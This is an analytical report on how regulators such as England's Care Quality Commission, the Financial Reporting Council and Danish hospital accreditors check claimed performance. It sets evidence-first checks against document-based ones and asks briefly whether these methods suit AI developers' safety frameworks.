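# Evidence-first and document-based inspection: how regulators check claimed performance, and whether the methods suit AI developers

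## What regulators check, and what "evidence-first" means

Regulators inspect hospitals, drug factories, nurseries, audit firms and many other organisations to check whether they work as safely and as well as they claim. Regulators want assurance, meaning justified confidence that those claims are true. The word also refers to the work of obtaining that confidence. In document-based assurance, inspectors judge an organisation mainly by its policies, plans, procedures and signed statements. In evidence-first assurance, the regulator requires evidence of actual performance before an inspection or approval, and uses it to decide what to inspect and what to conclude.

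Most regulators do some of both. The distinction matters because a hospital can have a thorough infection-control policy and still have a high infection rate. Some AI developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. An outsider checking whether the company follows that policy starts, much like a hospital inspector, with a document the organisation wrote about itself. Whether regulators' checks for hospitals and factories would work on AI developers depends on why those checks have worked or failed in the past.

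"Evidence-first" is not a settled legal term, and searches turned up no regulator that uses it as the name of a method. The nearest official label is the Human Tissue Authority's "Evidential Compliance Assessment". The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) is the British body that licenses mortuaries and other establishments that handle human tissue. The Association of Anatomical Pathology Technology's *HTA webinar* (2026) covers the assessment together with the requirements for "retrospective reporting reviews".

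"Evidence-based" inspection, a more common phrase with a different meaning, is the first criterion in the OECD's toolkit on regulatory enforcement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says inspectorates should use data to decide what to inspect and how, and should regularly evaluate whether their inspections do any good. An inspectorate could meet that standard even if its inspectors read only policies on site, as long as it used data to choose the sites. The OECD also warns against judging an inspectorate by how many visits it makes or violations it finds, because its staff then benefit from low compliance. It prefers to measure harm reduced, with compliance levels as a supplement where harm is slow to appear or hard to attribute.

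### Kind, producer and timing

The phrase "evidence-first" conflates three questions: what kind of evidence a regulator requires, who produces it, and whether the regulator receives it before, during or instead of a visit.

Regulators check several kinds of evidence. A plan, such as a cleaning procedure or a staffing policy, describes what an organisation intends to do. A record, such as an incident log or a maintenance entry, describes what somebody did. A measurement gives a quantity, such as an infection rate or the reading on a chimney monitor, and direct observation is what an inspector sees on site. Records, measurements and test results that show what happened count as performance evidence, but plans do not. Some documents combine several kinds of evidence, such as the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated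 use.

Inspectors often combine several kinds of evidence within a few hours. The *Early Years Inspectorate Regulatory Report* from Tusla, the Irish child and family agency, describes an unannounced inspection of a Montessori preschool. Inspectors used documents, direct observation and conversations with staff, and the session they examined ran from 12:15 to 15:45. Other checks rely more on measurement. The Joint Commission (2026), a large American body that accredits hospitals, launched certifications in perinatal care and cardiac surgery based on measured clinical outcomes, whereas its older certifications looked mainly at whether hospitals followed set processes. The new certifications are voluntary and open only to hospitals that the Joint Commission already accredits, so they will probably attract hospitals that expect to do well.

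Evidence also differs by who produces it, and performance evidence can come from an interested party. A self-report is information that the regulated organisation selects, produces and submits about itself. An attestation is a declaration, signed by the organisation, that it meets the requirements, usually with a penalty if the declaration is false. An independent source is one that the organisation does not control, such as payroll, insurance claims or a sealed monitor.

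Much of the evidence falls in between. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, asks online primary care services for information before an announced inspection. CQC's *When we will inspect online primary care services* lists patient survey results, a summary of complaints and serious adverse events from the past year, and examples of how the provider monitors quality. All of this concerns things that happened, but the provider writes the summary and picks the examples. For the Joint Commission's cardiac certification, hospitals reuse data that they already send to registries run by two specialist medical societies. The hospital still supplies the numbers, but it has less freedom to select them to suit the certification. The Joint Commission claims in its announcement that this strengthens data integrity, but does not test the claim there.

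Regulators collect evidence at almost every stage. CQC's *Planning assessments*, an older guidance document, describes gathering complaints and comments from staff and patients continuously, then asking for more evidence just before an inspection. Evidence can also replace the visit. Before approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a factory needs an inspection or a remote assessment, as the law firm Akin explains in *ConOps 2.0* (2026).

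Evidence collected early can still consist only of paperwork. According to the HTA's *Inspection guidance*, the authority may assess an establishment from a desk, by video call or on site, and may review practices "through documentation review". For example, a mortuary might send in its operating procedures and training policy for a desk-based assessment before any visit, and the regulator may never make one. If the documents include no record of what staff actually did, the assessors have evidence only of what the mortuary intends to do. An inspector who arrives unannounced and opens a fridge gets far better evidence, even though it comes later in the process.

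### Why regulators ask early, and what can go wrong

Inspectors are scarce. In 2016 the South African health regulator, the Office of Health Standards Compliance, had seven teams of five inspectors for more than 4,000 public hospitals and clinics, according to Business Day's *NHI pilot projects fail to reach targets* (2016). Its rules called for a second inspection within six months at any facility that scored below 70%. Over about three and a half years, 936 facilities scored below 70%, and 56 of them had a second inspection. The office lowered the threshold to 50% and aimed to reinspect a quarter of the facilities below it within the financial year.

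The ratio is still high ten years later in Bulgaria, a richer country, where just over 1,800 health inspectors cover more than 200,000 public premises and 39,000 medical establishments, or roughly 130 sites each. Since 1 October 2026, these inspectors have been able to use a mobile device during a check to see what colleagues previously found at the site and what they ordered the owner to fix, according to *New system gives health inspectors the history of every site* (title translated), an article in the newspaper 24 Chasa.

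Visits also take a lot of staff. The CQC's older planning guidance put an inspection team for an NHS trust, the organisation that runs one or more public hospitals, at up to 50 people. Inspectors who have read the incident logs beforehand can go straight to the ward where the numbers look odd and skip the places where nothing does, which shortens the visit. Early evidence also helps because a visit covers only a day or two. Nicolette Harrison, writing as the HTA's director of regulation in *The role of inspections*, calls an inspection a "snapshot assessment" and relies on the establishment's history for the longer view. Lesiba Rashokeng of the South African regulator spoke at a conference reported in *South Africa's hospitals show 'uneven capability'*, by the local accreditation body COHSASA. He warned that a compliant hospital is not necessarily a high-performing one, and that hospitals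 prepare for inspections instead of keeping up their standards between them.

When inspectors target sites where they expect trouble, their findings no longer describe the sector as a whole. In 2016, a South African health official dismissed the regulator's poor results for a group of pilot districts on these grounds, arguing that nobody could draw conclusions about the districts because inspectors had concentrated on weak facilities. To learn how common failure is, a regulator also needs to inspect some sites at random.

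Asking for evidence in advance also gives an organisation time to choose what to send. A clinic that must send ten patient files will be tempted to send its ten best unless the regulator names the ten. It can also fabricate evidence, since staff who keep their own cleaning log can record rounds that nobody made. Evidence can also become outdated. The CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* lists ratings "that may not reflect current performance" among providers' complaints.

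*Reimagining healthcare regulation to enable improvement, learning, and safety* (Kok, Clark and colleagues, BMJ, March 2026) notes that care providers often report that regulation adds administration and reduces their capacity for care. This burden falls unevenly, because a large hospital has a department to assemble evidence, while the manager who compiles it in a small care home probably also covers night shifts when staff are absent.

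### Decoupling

Kok and colleagues use "decoupling" to describe an organisation following rules in form but not in spirit, so that its practice differs from its policy. They connect it to a distinction from safety research between "work as imagined", the job as the people who write procedures picture it, and the job as staff actually do it. Decoupling need not involve lying. A nurse who has no time to complete a checklist at each bedside might sign it at the end of the shift instead. The checklist would then be complete, but an inspector who read only that document could not tell that the process had not taken place as described.

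One of the article's own examples suggests that measuring outcomes doesn't solve this problem. The Dutch health inspectorate had hospitals publicly report how often the join between two ends of bowel leaked after colorectal surgery, a dangerous complication. At one hospital, the leakage rate fell while the number of stomas rose. A stoma is an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that the bowel empties into a bag. When surgeons create one in place of a join, there is no join that could leak. The hospital's figure was accurate and came from real operations, but it had improved at some patients' expense. The problem came to light in regular meetings between the inspectorate and the surgeons' professional society, which led to a revised indicator.

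*Reimagining healthcare regulation* illustrates its argument with cases its authors picked, so it cannot show how common decoupling is. Some of those authors also work for the regulators concerned. The Dutch case does show that hard outcome data can mislead a regulator that tracks only one measure.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example can show how much a regulator learns from a check. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, of which 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. A regulator who picks a site at random has a 20% chance of picking an unsafe one.

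The regulator first checks documents. Nearly all safe sites have their policies in order, and 98% of safe sites pass. But policies are easy to write or buy, so 90% of unsafe sites pass too. Next the regulator asks for performance evidence and names the records it wants to see. 95% of safe sites pass this check, but only 30% of unsafe ones do. In a third version, the regulator asks for the same sort of records but lets each site choose which ones to send. Unsafe sites send records from their good weeks, and 70% of them pass.

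| Check | Safe sites that pass (of 800) | Unsafe sites that pass (of 200) | Total passes | Share of passes that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 784 | 180 | 964 | 19% |
| Performance records that the regulator chooses | 760 | 60 | 820 | 7% |
| Performance records that the site chooses | 760 | 140 | 900 | 16% |

A document check lowers the chance that an approved site is unsafe only from 20% to 19%. A performance check lowers it to 7%. When sites choose the records, the chance rises to 16%, which removes most of the benefit even though the evidence is still nominally about performance.

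The arithmetic behind the table is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Before any check, the odds that a site is unsafe are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A pass multiplies those odds by a ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of unsafe sites that pass ÷ share of safe sites that pass)

For documents, the ratio of the unsafe sites' pass rate to the safe sites' pass rate is 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, so a pass barely changes the odds that a site is unsafe. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, for records that the regulator chooses, and about 0.74 for records that the site chooses. Raising the pass rate for safe sites makes almost no difference, since 18% of passing sites would still be unsafe even if every safe site passed the document check. In general, a pass is informative only if unsafe sites would often fail. Verifying a claim therefore takes more than reading documents.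 It means testing the claim against evidence that could have shown it to be false, and a file that nearly any site could assemble does not provide that test.

Of the 36 sites that fail the document check, 20 are unsafe. Of the 180 that fail the performance check, 140 are unsafe and 40 are safe sites that had a bad month or kept poor records. Closing every site that failed would be unfair to those 40, which is one reason for a regulator to treat early evidence as grounds for a visit and judge the site only afterwards.

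In practice, regulators don't start with these percentages. An inspectorate knows how many sites passed, but usually not how many of those were unsafe, because the check was its means of finding out. To measure that, someone has to compare the check's results with a separate source on the same sites, such as patient deaths, payroll data or a second inspection by people who have not seen the first result.

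### The Financial Reporting Council's change of 2026

Not every regulator is moving towards closer inspection of performance. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) supervises the British firms that audit company accounts. City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* recounts how the FRC tightened its supervision after the collapses of Carillion, BHS and Patisserie Valerie. One of its main tools was grading the files of finished audits. These grades are fairly direct evidence of performance, because an outside inspector looks at work the firm has already done and signed.

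In March 2026 the FRC announced that it would instead centre supervision on firms' "systems of quality management", the internal arrangements by which an audit firm spots risks to its work and monitors its own quality. According to the FRC's *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), firms that consistently produce good audits will face fewer graded file inspections, and the FRC no longer aims to inspect the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies listed in London, over a five-year period. Where the FRC has confidence in a firm's system, it will mainly examine changes to it. The new approach began in April 2026 with a trial year for the twelve largest firms.

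The case for the change is that a regulator can read only a small sample of files, while a sound internal system affects every audit a firm carries out. The change also gives firms a reason to invest in these systems. Accountancy Age's *The FRC's "evolution"* (2026) calls the lighter burden a "quality dividend", though the question in its headline is whether this is a return to soft regulation. Investors and others who rely on audits told the FRC during its consultation that independent file inspections were important to them. Smaller audit firms worried that fewer inspections at the big firms would shift the burden of supervision onto them.

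In its July 2026 review of audit quality, the FRC reported that the smallest firms persistently lagged behind the largest, particularly in developing their quality systems. CPIA's *FRC audit quality 2026* reports that, outside the six largest firms, fewer than half of the inspected audits of public-interest entities (a category that includes listed companies) achieved a positive outcome.

Graded inspections will continue in smaller numbers, and a firm earns the lighter regime partly through good results on files that inspectors have already read. The change is therefore not a return to document-based assurance, but it does shift the balance towards evidence that the firm produces about itself. As in the worked example, confidence in a quality system is useful evidence only if a firm that did bad audits would often fail to earn it. The FRC plans to test this with "corroboratory inspections",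 in which its own staff check whether the results of a firm's internal monitoring were correct. It is still piloting these inspections, and had not yet developed a framework for them when it announced the change.

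## The Care Quality Commission in England

For more than a decade, CQC has tried to use information gathered before visits to decide which health and care services to inspect first. In the mid-2010s it had about 1,400 inspectors for 30,261 registered providers at 49,528 locations (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, *Intelligent Monitoring?*, 2016). CQC is a useful case because outside researchers compared its predictions with what inspectors later found.

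About three months before inspecting a hospital or other healthcare provider, CQC would send it a "provider information request", so that inspectors had the provider's own account before they arrived. CQC paused these requests in March 2020 and had not resumed them by October 2024, when Mike Richards, a former CQC chief inspector of hospitals, reviewed the organisation. In *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation*, Richards (2024) notes that dental practices had also stopped sending their returns, although these had given some indication of risk. CQC kept an annual return for adult social care, which covers care homes and care in people's own homes. One social care leader complained to Richards that the return takes hours and brings no feedback.

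CQC also used statistics that the NHS already collected and comments about services. Its early tool, the Quality and Risk Profile, combined hundreds of weighted indicators with comments that staff coded by hand. It produced a separate risk score for each of CQC's 16 essential standards nine times a year. Critics found the profiles complicated, out of date and poor at predicting risk (Griffiths, 2017). CQC dropped them after the public inquiry into excess deaths and poor care at Stafford Hospital.

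### Intelligent Monitoring

The replacement, which CQC introduced in 2013 and called Intelligent Monitoring, was much simpler. CQC and the consultancy McKinsey chose about 150 indicators for NHS hospital trusts, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblowers' reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. For each indicator, CQC compared the trust with the norm or with a fixed target. It gave the trust 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk, then divided the total by the worst total the trust could have scored:

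risk score = points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

Suppose 150 indicators apply to a trust, each scoring one point for risk or two for elevated risk, so the worst possible total is 300. If nine indicators show risk and three show elevated risk, the trust has 15 points and a risk score of 5%. CQC sorted trusts into six bands by score. Band 1, the highest risk, began at 7%, and band 6 covered everything below 2.5%. For this trust, band 1 would begin at 21 points and band 6 would end at 7. The 14-point difference equals only seven indicators at elevated risk. All indicators had equal weight, so a flag for flu vaccination added as many points as a flag for deaths at the same risk level.

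CQC planned to inspect every trust once by July 2016, whatever its score. After that, it would use the scores to help choose which trusts to inspect again.

### Whether the scores predicted ratings

Because CQC was visiting trusts in every risk band, Griffiths and colleagues could check the risk scores against what inspectors found at both low-risk and high-risk trusts. They used all 103 inspections, covering 90 trusts, that CQC completed and published between October 2013 and September 2015. They paired each trust's overall rating (Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate) with the last risk score published before the inspection began, on average 77 days earlier.

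CQC adjusted some bands by hand, moving any trust in "special measures", a status for trusts whose managers could not fix serious problems alone, into the top band. The researchers used the unadjusted scores so that the test measured only what the statistics could predict.

| Risk band before the inspection | Rated Outstanding or Good | Rated Requires Improvement or Inadequate | Share rated below Good |
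|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts in the low-risk bands received slightly worse ratings than trusts in the high-risk bands. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a low-risk score multiplied the odds of a poor rating by about 1.1, whereas a useful one would have lowered them. The exact scores were no better at predicting ratings. Each extra percentage point of risk was associated with a 7% rise in the odds of a poor rating, but the margin of error ran from a 9% fall to a 26% rise.

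The tool did somewhat better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in band 1 Inadequate (22%), against 7 of the other 76 (9%). This difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). A regulator that inspected only band 1 would also have missed 7 of the 13 Inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues concluded that CQC could not use the tool to set priorities, but their data are too limited to support that conclusion for the worst trusts. On a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.62 for Inadequate trusts, with a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.78. Thirteen Inadequate ratings are too few to show whether the tool was useless or moderately good at predicting them. CQC may also have used other intelligence to bring some inspections forward, which could have made the tool look better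 or worse than it was.

The researchers could not say why the scores failed. Equal weighting may have obscured the few indicators that mattered, or a single score for a whole trust may have hidden one bad department. The ratings may also have been unreliable, or the inspectors and the statistics may have been measuring different things.

A later study of acute hospitals, *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, examined the same problem. The indicators failed to predict the ratings of the vast majority of trusts, according to a review by the King's Fund, an independent health charity (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025, *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care*).

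In *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested whether better weights would help indicators predict CQC's ratings. They studied 5,988 general practices, using 32 indicators of areas such as prescribing, chronic illness and patient satisfaction. Instead of counting every indicator equally, they fitted a statistical model to find the weights that best matched the ratings. The model got 79.7% of ratings right, but guessing "Good" every time would have done slightly better, because CQC had rated 80.5% of these practices Good. The model identified none of the 172 practices that CQC rated Inadequate. Some of the data were more than two years old by the time inspectors arrived.

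The model looks better if it is used only to suggest which practices to inspect first. It predicted a rating below Good for 232 practices, and 108 of them (47%) received one, compared with 15% of all the practices. An inspector who began with that list would have found practices rated below Good about three times as often as one who picked at random. The list still missed 792 of the 900 practices that CQC rated below Good. The comparison also overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted it to the same practices whose ratings it then predicted.

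The research charity Picker found much the same using the national survey of GP patients. Its decision trees predicted ratings no better than assuming that every practice was Good, but answers to a set of survey questions could be used to identify practices at higher risk of a poor rating. More recent data may also help. Fenney and colleagues describe a score, built from patients' comments on NHS and patient-feedback websites, Facebook and Twitter, that was associated with hospitals' later ratings.

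### Checking the ratings against prescriptions

All of these studies treat the inspectors' rating as correct. Allen and colleagues note that CQC inspectors disagreed in their judgements when researchers gave them short case descriptions based on real inspections. Teams of inspectors are more reliable, but a small care home may get only one inspector.

Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, compared ratings with evidence that inspectors did not produce. They followed monthly prescriptions at 6,771 general practices from April 2013 to June 2019. They chose four measures that CQC itself monitored:

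- how many antibiotics a practice prescribed, adjusted for the age and sex of its patients
- what share of those antibiotics were broad-spectrum, which doctors should generally avoid when a narrower drug would work
- how many hypnotics, such as sleeping pills, it prescribed
- what share of its anti-inflammatory drugs were ibuprofen or naproxen, which carry lower risks than the alternatives

The ratings reflected real differences between practices. Before CQC began its inspections in September 2014, practices later rated Inadequate were already prescribing worse than those later rated Good. The share of their anti-inflammatory prescriptions that were for ibuprofen or naproxen was 3.4 percentage points lower; the average for all practices was 67.6%. The differences on the other measures were mostly in the expected direction, though only some were statistically significant.

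CQC inspected practices at different times, so the researchers tested whether inspections had an effect by comparing practices that had just been inspected with those still waiting. In the six months after an inspection, none of the four measures changed significantly overall. Practices rated Requires Improvement raised their share of ibuprofen and naproxen by 0.8 percentage points, while those rated Outstanding prescribed slightly more antibiotics. The gap between well-rated and badly rated practices continued to narrow after that.

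Part of this narrowing may be regression to the mean. A practice inspected during a bad spell would probably have improved anyway, and one inspected during a good spell would probably have got worse. Prescribing is also a small part of a practice's work, so inspections may have had benefits that these measures missed. Still, CQC was monitoring these four measures, and there is little sign that its visits improved them.

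### The single assessment framework

CQC's 2021 strategy relied even more heavily on data. CQC planned to monitor services continuously through "always on" surveillance and to update ratings frequently. In a 2022 survey of NHS trusts by their membership body, 91% supported the shift to a risk-based approach with data-based surveillance and frequent updates.

The strategy led to the single assessment framework, which CQC began to roll out in November 2023. It applied one method to every service that CQC rates, including hospitals, general practices, care homes and ambulance services. The framework kept CQC's five long-standing questions about whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. It grouped 34 "quality statements" under these questions, on topics such as staffing, infection control and consent to treatment.

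For each statement, assessors sorted their evidence into six categories:

- people's experience of the service
- feedback from staff and leaders
- feedback from partners, such as the bodies that pay for care
- observation
- processes
- outcomes

Inspectors scored each relevant category of evidence from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the scores fed into a rating. The 34 statements and six categories allowed up to 204 scores, although no inspection used all of them. Inspectors had used the same kinds of evidence for years, but each kind now had its own score and, in principle, equal weight.

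Weighting all categories equally can hide serious problems. A surgical unit that scored 3 in five categories and 1 for outcomes, because too many of its patients died, would average 2.7, which is closer to 3 than to 2. Richards thought the framework stressed patients' experience at the expense of outcomes. Patients of the breast surgeon Ian Paterson and the GP Harold Shipman at first reported good experiences, but their outcomes were disastrous.

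CQC also rated services on partial evidence. In adult social care, it initially assessed only five of the 34 statements, later raising this to ten or more, and filled the gaps with older ratings. Wythenshawe Hospital's overall rating was dated 2023, but three of the five underlying ratings came from 2019, according to *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings*, which accompanied a review of CQC by the doctor Penny Dash. A service that improved could be unable to raise its rating because the old scores still counted towards it.

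### What the Dash and Richards reviews found

Dash published interim findings in July 2024. Richards, whose report followed in October, wrote that his findings were entirely in line with hers. Both found too few inspections, a backlog of new services waiting to register, reports that took months to appear and ratings that were years old. CQC carried out more than 16,000 inspections in 2019/20 and only around 7,000 in 2023/24. Its plan for continuous monitoring had left ratings more out of date. Their average age almost doubled, from two years in 2020 to nearly four in 2024, and for general practices it reached five and a half.

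Some faults were in the idea itself. A dental practice and a large hospital differ too much for the same statements and evidence to suit both. Richards also objected to scoring each category, because inspectors lost the freedom to judge a service as a whole and could adjust scores to reach the rating they wanted. In adult social care, at least 96 services, roughly a tenth of those assessed, received a Good rating despite breaching regulations. Under the old method, a service that breached the fundamental standards could not have received that rating. Staff had also compared the ratings of about 150 general practices assessed under the old method with those of about 150 others assessed under the new one. They found major differences, although the practices themselves probably differed to some extent.

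CQC's new software for holding the evidence, the "regulatory platform", made matters worse. Uploading material for each statement took so long that it could delay a report by several months, and providers struggled to submit documents through the online portal. CQC already had access to 21 of the 32 national clinical audits, which measure the quality of treatment for particular conditions, but slow progress on the platform made it harder to use such data in assessments.

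Staffing and structure were a separate problem. CQC had merged its specialist teams, so people with a background in social care sometimes inspected hospitals. It had also split the inspector's job, so an inspector visited the service and an "assessor" who had never seen it wrote the report. Hospital inspectors no longer kept up relationships with particular trusts, and CQC staff told Richards that this had seriously harmed their ability to spot trouble early. An inspector who speaks to a trust every month may hear about a failing department long before the problem appears in national statistics.

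CQC could have caught many of these faults before the launch. Several organisations representing providers had warned it against introducing a new framework, a new structure and new software at the same time. Providers had welcomed the concept in consultation, but CQC did not formally consult them on the finished framework and did very little piloting.

Richards admitted that the effects of the three changes were hard to separate. He relied mainly on interviews and group meetings with CQC staff and providers, and many providers could not tell whether the framework or its rollout had caused the problems. He had also helped run the system that the framework replaced, and he recommended going back to much of it. His view that the old method was better therefore depends partly on his own judgement, unlike the falling number of inspections and the ageing ratings.

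### The King's Fund review

While rebuilding its approach, CQC commissioned the King's Fund to review the evidence on regulation. Fenney and colleagues read 162 documents in full, interviewed ten experts and published their findings in December 2025. Kieran Walshe, one of the four reviewers, also co-wrote the general-practice studies described above, so the review's assessment of that research is not fully independent.

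The review is cautious about risk-based regulation, in which a regulator gives more scrutiny to organisations that seem to pose more risk. The approach is popular and makes sense in theory, but the review found little evidence that it consistently achieves its aims, and no agreement on how to do it. Information about risk is always incomplete. CQC has far more data on NHS hospitals than on care homes, and Intelligent Monitoring did not work well even for hospitals. The review found no published test of its successor, CQC Insight, which has changed little since 2017 outside primary care.

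An earlier English regulator, the Healthcare Commission, had seemed to do better. It inspected one group of NHS trusts that its data marked as higher risk and another chosen at random, and found more breaches of standards in the higher-risk group. However, the inspectors knew which group each trust was in, so they may have looked harder for breaches in the higher-risk trusts.

The review also stresses the importance of people who know the provider. The Dutch health inspectorate ran into significant problems when it moved risk assessment from local to national teams, because the local inspectors' informal knowledge had been essential for interpreting the data. The review also notes that English hospitals gamed performance targets in the 2000s, so data can mislead a regulator much as the Dutch figures on bowel surgery did.

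### The rebuilding of 2026

CQC began to dismantle the framework before the King's Fund reported. On 2 December 2024, CQC stopped scoring each category of evidence and scored only the quality statements, although its software had not yet been updated to reflect the change. In a 2025 consultation, it proposed going back to separate frameworks for each sector. In the consultation document, quoted by the law firm Bevan Brittan, CQC acknowledged that it needed to describe more clearly "what good looks like" in different kinds of service.

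By March 2026 CQC had four draft frameworks, each describing what Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement and Inadequate care look like in its sector. CQC's *Our March update* also reports support for removing scores. Inspectors would then use the written descriptions to decide directly whether a service is, for example, safe or well led. This would restore the judgement that Richards wanted, but consistency would depend more on how well inspectors know the sector and how similarly they read the descriptions.

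This time CQC is testing its new method before launching it. *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026) describes pilots from June to October 2026 in services of different types, sizes and levels of risk. The pilots run alongside ordinary inspections, and each provider receives two reports, one under the current method and one under the draft. Only the report under the current method affects the provider's rating.

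Two reports on the same service should show where the methods disagree more clearly than the comparison of different general practices could, but not which method is right. CQC has said that the pilots will test whether providers can understand how it reached its judgements, but a provider can understand how CQC reached a rating even when the rating is wrong. Taking part is voluntary, so services with something to hide may have stayed away. CQC scheduled the final evaluation for November 2026, but searches found no published results.

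The timetable may be slipping. In December 2025, Healthcare Conferences UK's *CQC Announces Improvement Plans for 2026* (2025) reported that the final frameworks were likely in summer 2026 and that implementation would start at the end of that year. In late August 2026, CQC was still piloting drafts and planning more talks with each sector in the autumn. Its pace of assessments had partly recovered by then. It had completed 9,646, already more than its target of 9,000 by the end of September.

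Hospital leaders have not yet seen much improvement. NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* (2026) describes a survey in which 30% said the quality of inspections had improved over the past year, 46% saw no change and 19% said it had got worse. Only 13% agreed that the benefits of their latest inspection justified its cost. The NHS Alliance represents the organisations that CQC inspects, which have an interest in lighter regulation. But their complaints about factual errors and reports that take more than a year concern basic competence, and an outsider could check them.

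### Choosing where to inspect

CQC still sorts services by risk. According to a public description, its risk tool uses three categories (Medium, High and Very High) and refreshes about 46,000 scores a month. The tool uses statistical models for adult social care, general practice, independent healthcare, and urgent and emergency care. For all other services, it assigns categories using only rules about past ratings. If one of these services was rated Good five years ago and has since declined, it could therefore stay in a lower category because no inspector has been back.

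The general-practice results suggest using such scores to add services to the inspection list. The scores are much weaker grounds for leaving a service off, since most of the poorly rated practices looked fine in the data. According to Fenney and colleagues, the Joint Commission, the American hospital accreditor, gathers extensive information on risk to inform its inspections but does not use it to vary how often or how intensively it inspects. In 2016, Griffiths and colleagues suggested random or systematic inspection for CQC, partly because about 80% of the inspections in their sample had ended in a rating below Good. Careful targeting achieves little when most trusts have problems.

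These prediction studies tested statistics, not the provider information returns. Hospitals and practices would have produced many of those statistics even without an inspection. A provider writing a return for its own inspection can more easily make itself look good, but it can also disclose problems that no national dataset records, such as a ward having just lost its senior nurse. To find out which effect is stronger, CQC would have to collect returns from a random sample of services, inspect all of them with teams that had not read the returns, and compare the returns with the inspection findings.

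## Hospital surveys and what controlled studies found

Researchers have run experiments on hospital accreditation visits. An accreditation body sends a team to judge a hospital against written standards, then decides whether to approve it. Accreditors call the visit a survey and the team's members surveyors. More than 70 countries have such programmes, and most fix the survey date 6 to 12 months ahead, as Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) note in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. Critics say that this lets hospitals put on a show for the surveyors and that preparing takes staff away from patients.

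### From manuals to tracers

*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) describes the Danish programme's 82 standards and 473 performance indicators. Surveyors use some indicators to check whether a hospital has a written guideline, and others to check whether staff follow it, whether the hospital monitors the results, and whether it acts on them. A surveyor can check for a guideline without leaving the office, but has to visit the wards to find out whether staff follow it.

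Surveyors for the Joint Commission, the American accreditor, used to spend much of a visit reading policy manuals. They now use "tracers", in which they follow a patient's care through the hospital. For a stroke patient, a surveyor might start in the emergency department, then visit the scanning room, the ward and the pharmacy. At each stop, the surveyor can compare the patient's record with the hospital's guidelines and ask staff how they do tasks such as confirming a patient's identity before giving a drug. If the surveyor picks the patient, the hospital has less chance to show only its best work.

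The Joint Commission moved to unannounced surveys in 2006. Its surveyors arrive every 18 to 36 months and stay for about a week. They watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and write notes, according to Miller's Harvard Medical School article *Under Scrutiny*. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation and, in extreme cases, close. Hospitals therefore prepare even though they don't know the date, and many train their staff in "survey readiness", according to AcademyHealth.

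### The Danish trial

Before 2014, the only direct test of short notice came from two Australian accreditation programmes. Organisations received worse ratings on short-notice surveys than on their most recent survey with advance notice. But each organisation's performance could have changed between the two surveys.

Danish hospitals had only had announced surveys, and doctors complained about the paperwork. The national accreditation institute, IKAS, wanted to know whether to switch to unannounced surveys in 2016, so it funded a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to one type or the other.

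All 30 of the country's public hospitals were invited, and 23 took part: 15 general, 5 psychiatric and 3 university hospitals. The researchers assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and believed the survey would take place in the two days before that meeting. The announced surveys took place then, but the unannounced ones took place about three months earlier.

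A doctor and a nurse carried out each survey, using a tracer method that the researchers had standardised for the trial. The researchers drew the teams at random from nine surveyors, none of whom surveyed hospitals in their own region. The teams checked up to 113 indicators in each department they visited, and 102 of these concerned what staff did in practice. They graded most indicators on a four-point scale, from "consistent implementation" to "failure of implementation". The researchers counted anything below the top grade as a failure.

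| | Unannounced (12 hospitals) | Announced (11 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 8,519 | 7,683 |
| Consistent implementation | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Anything less | 4.0% | 3.5% |

After adjustment for differences between indicators, hospitals in the unannounced group showed consistent implementation 0.6 percentage points less often than the announced group. The margin of error ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Eight of the standards were critical to patient safety, and a hospital that failed one could lose its full accreditation. All 23 hospitals fully met the same two of these eight, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other six.

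Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no better at detecting problems. Their trial does make a large difference unlikely. They had planned for failure rates of 5% in the announced group and 10% in the unannounced group, and a gap that large is well outside the margin of error. But a difference of 2.5 points is still possible and would matter. If announced surveys find failures in 3.5% of measurements, unannounced ones could be finding them in 6%, about 70% more.

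The number of measurements also makes the trial look more precise than it was. Two wards in the same hospital share managers, training and equipment, so the second ward adds less information than a ward somewhere else would. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect", by which they divide the number of measurements:

design effect = 1 + (measurements per hospital − 1) × correlation within a hospital

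The study had about 704 measurements per hospital. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01, which gives a design effect of about 8 and makes the 16,202 measurements equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. They found a correlation of 0.11, which gives a design effect of about 78 and makes the measurements equivalent to only about 200. The researchers calculated their margin of error differently, by repeatedly resampling whole hospitals, and it was narrower than 200 independent measurements would suggest. But 22 of their 100 resamples gave no usable result, so the true margin may be wider than the published one.

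### Why notice might not have mattered in Denmark

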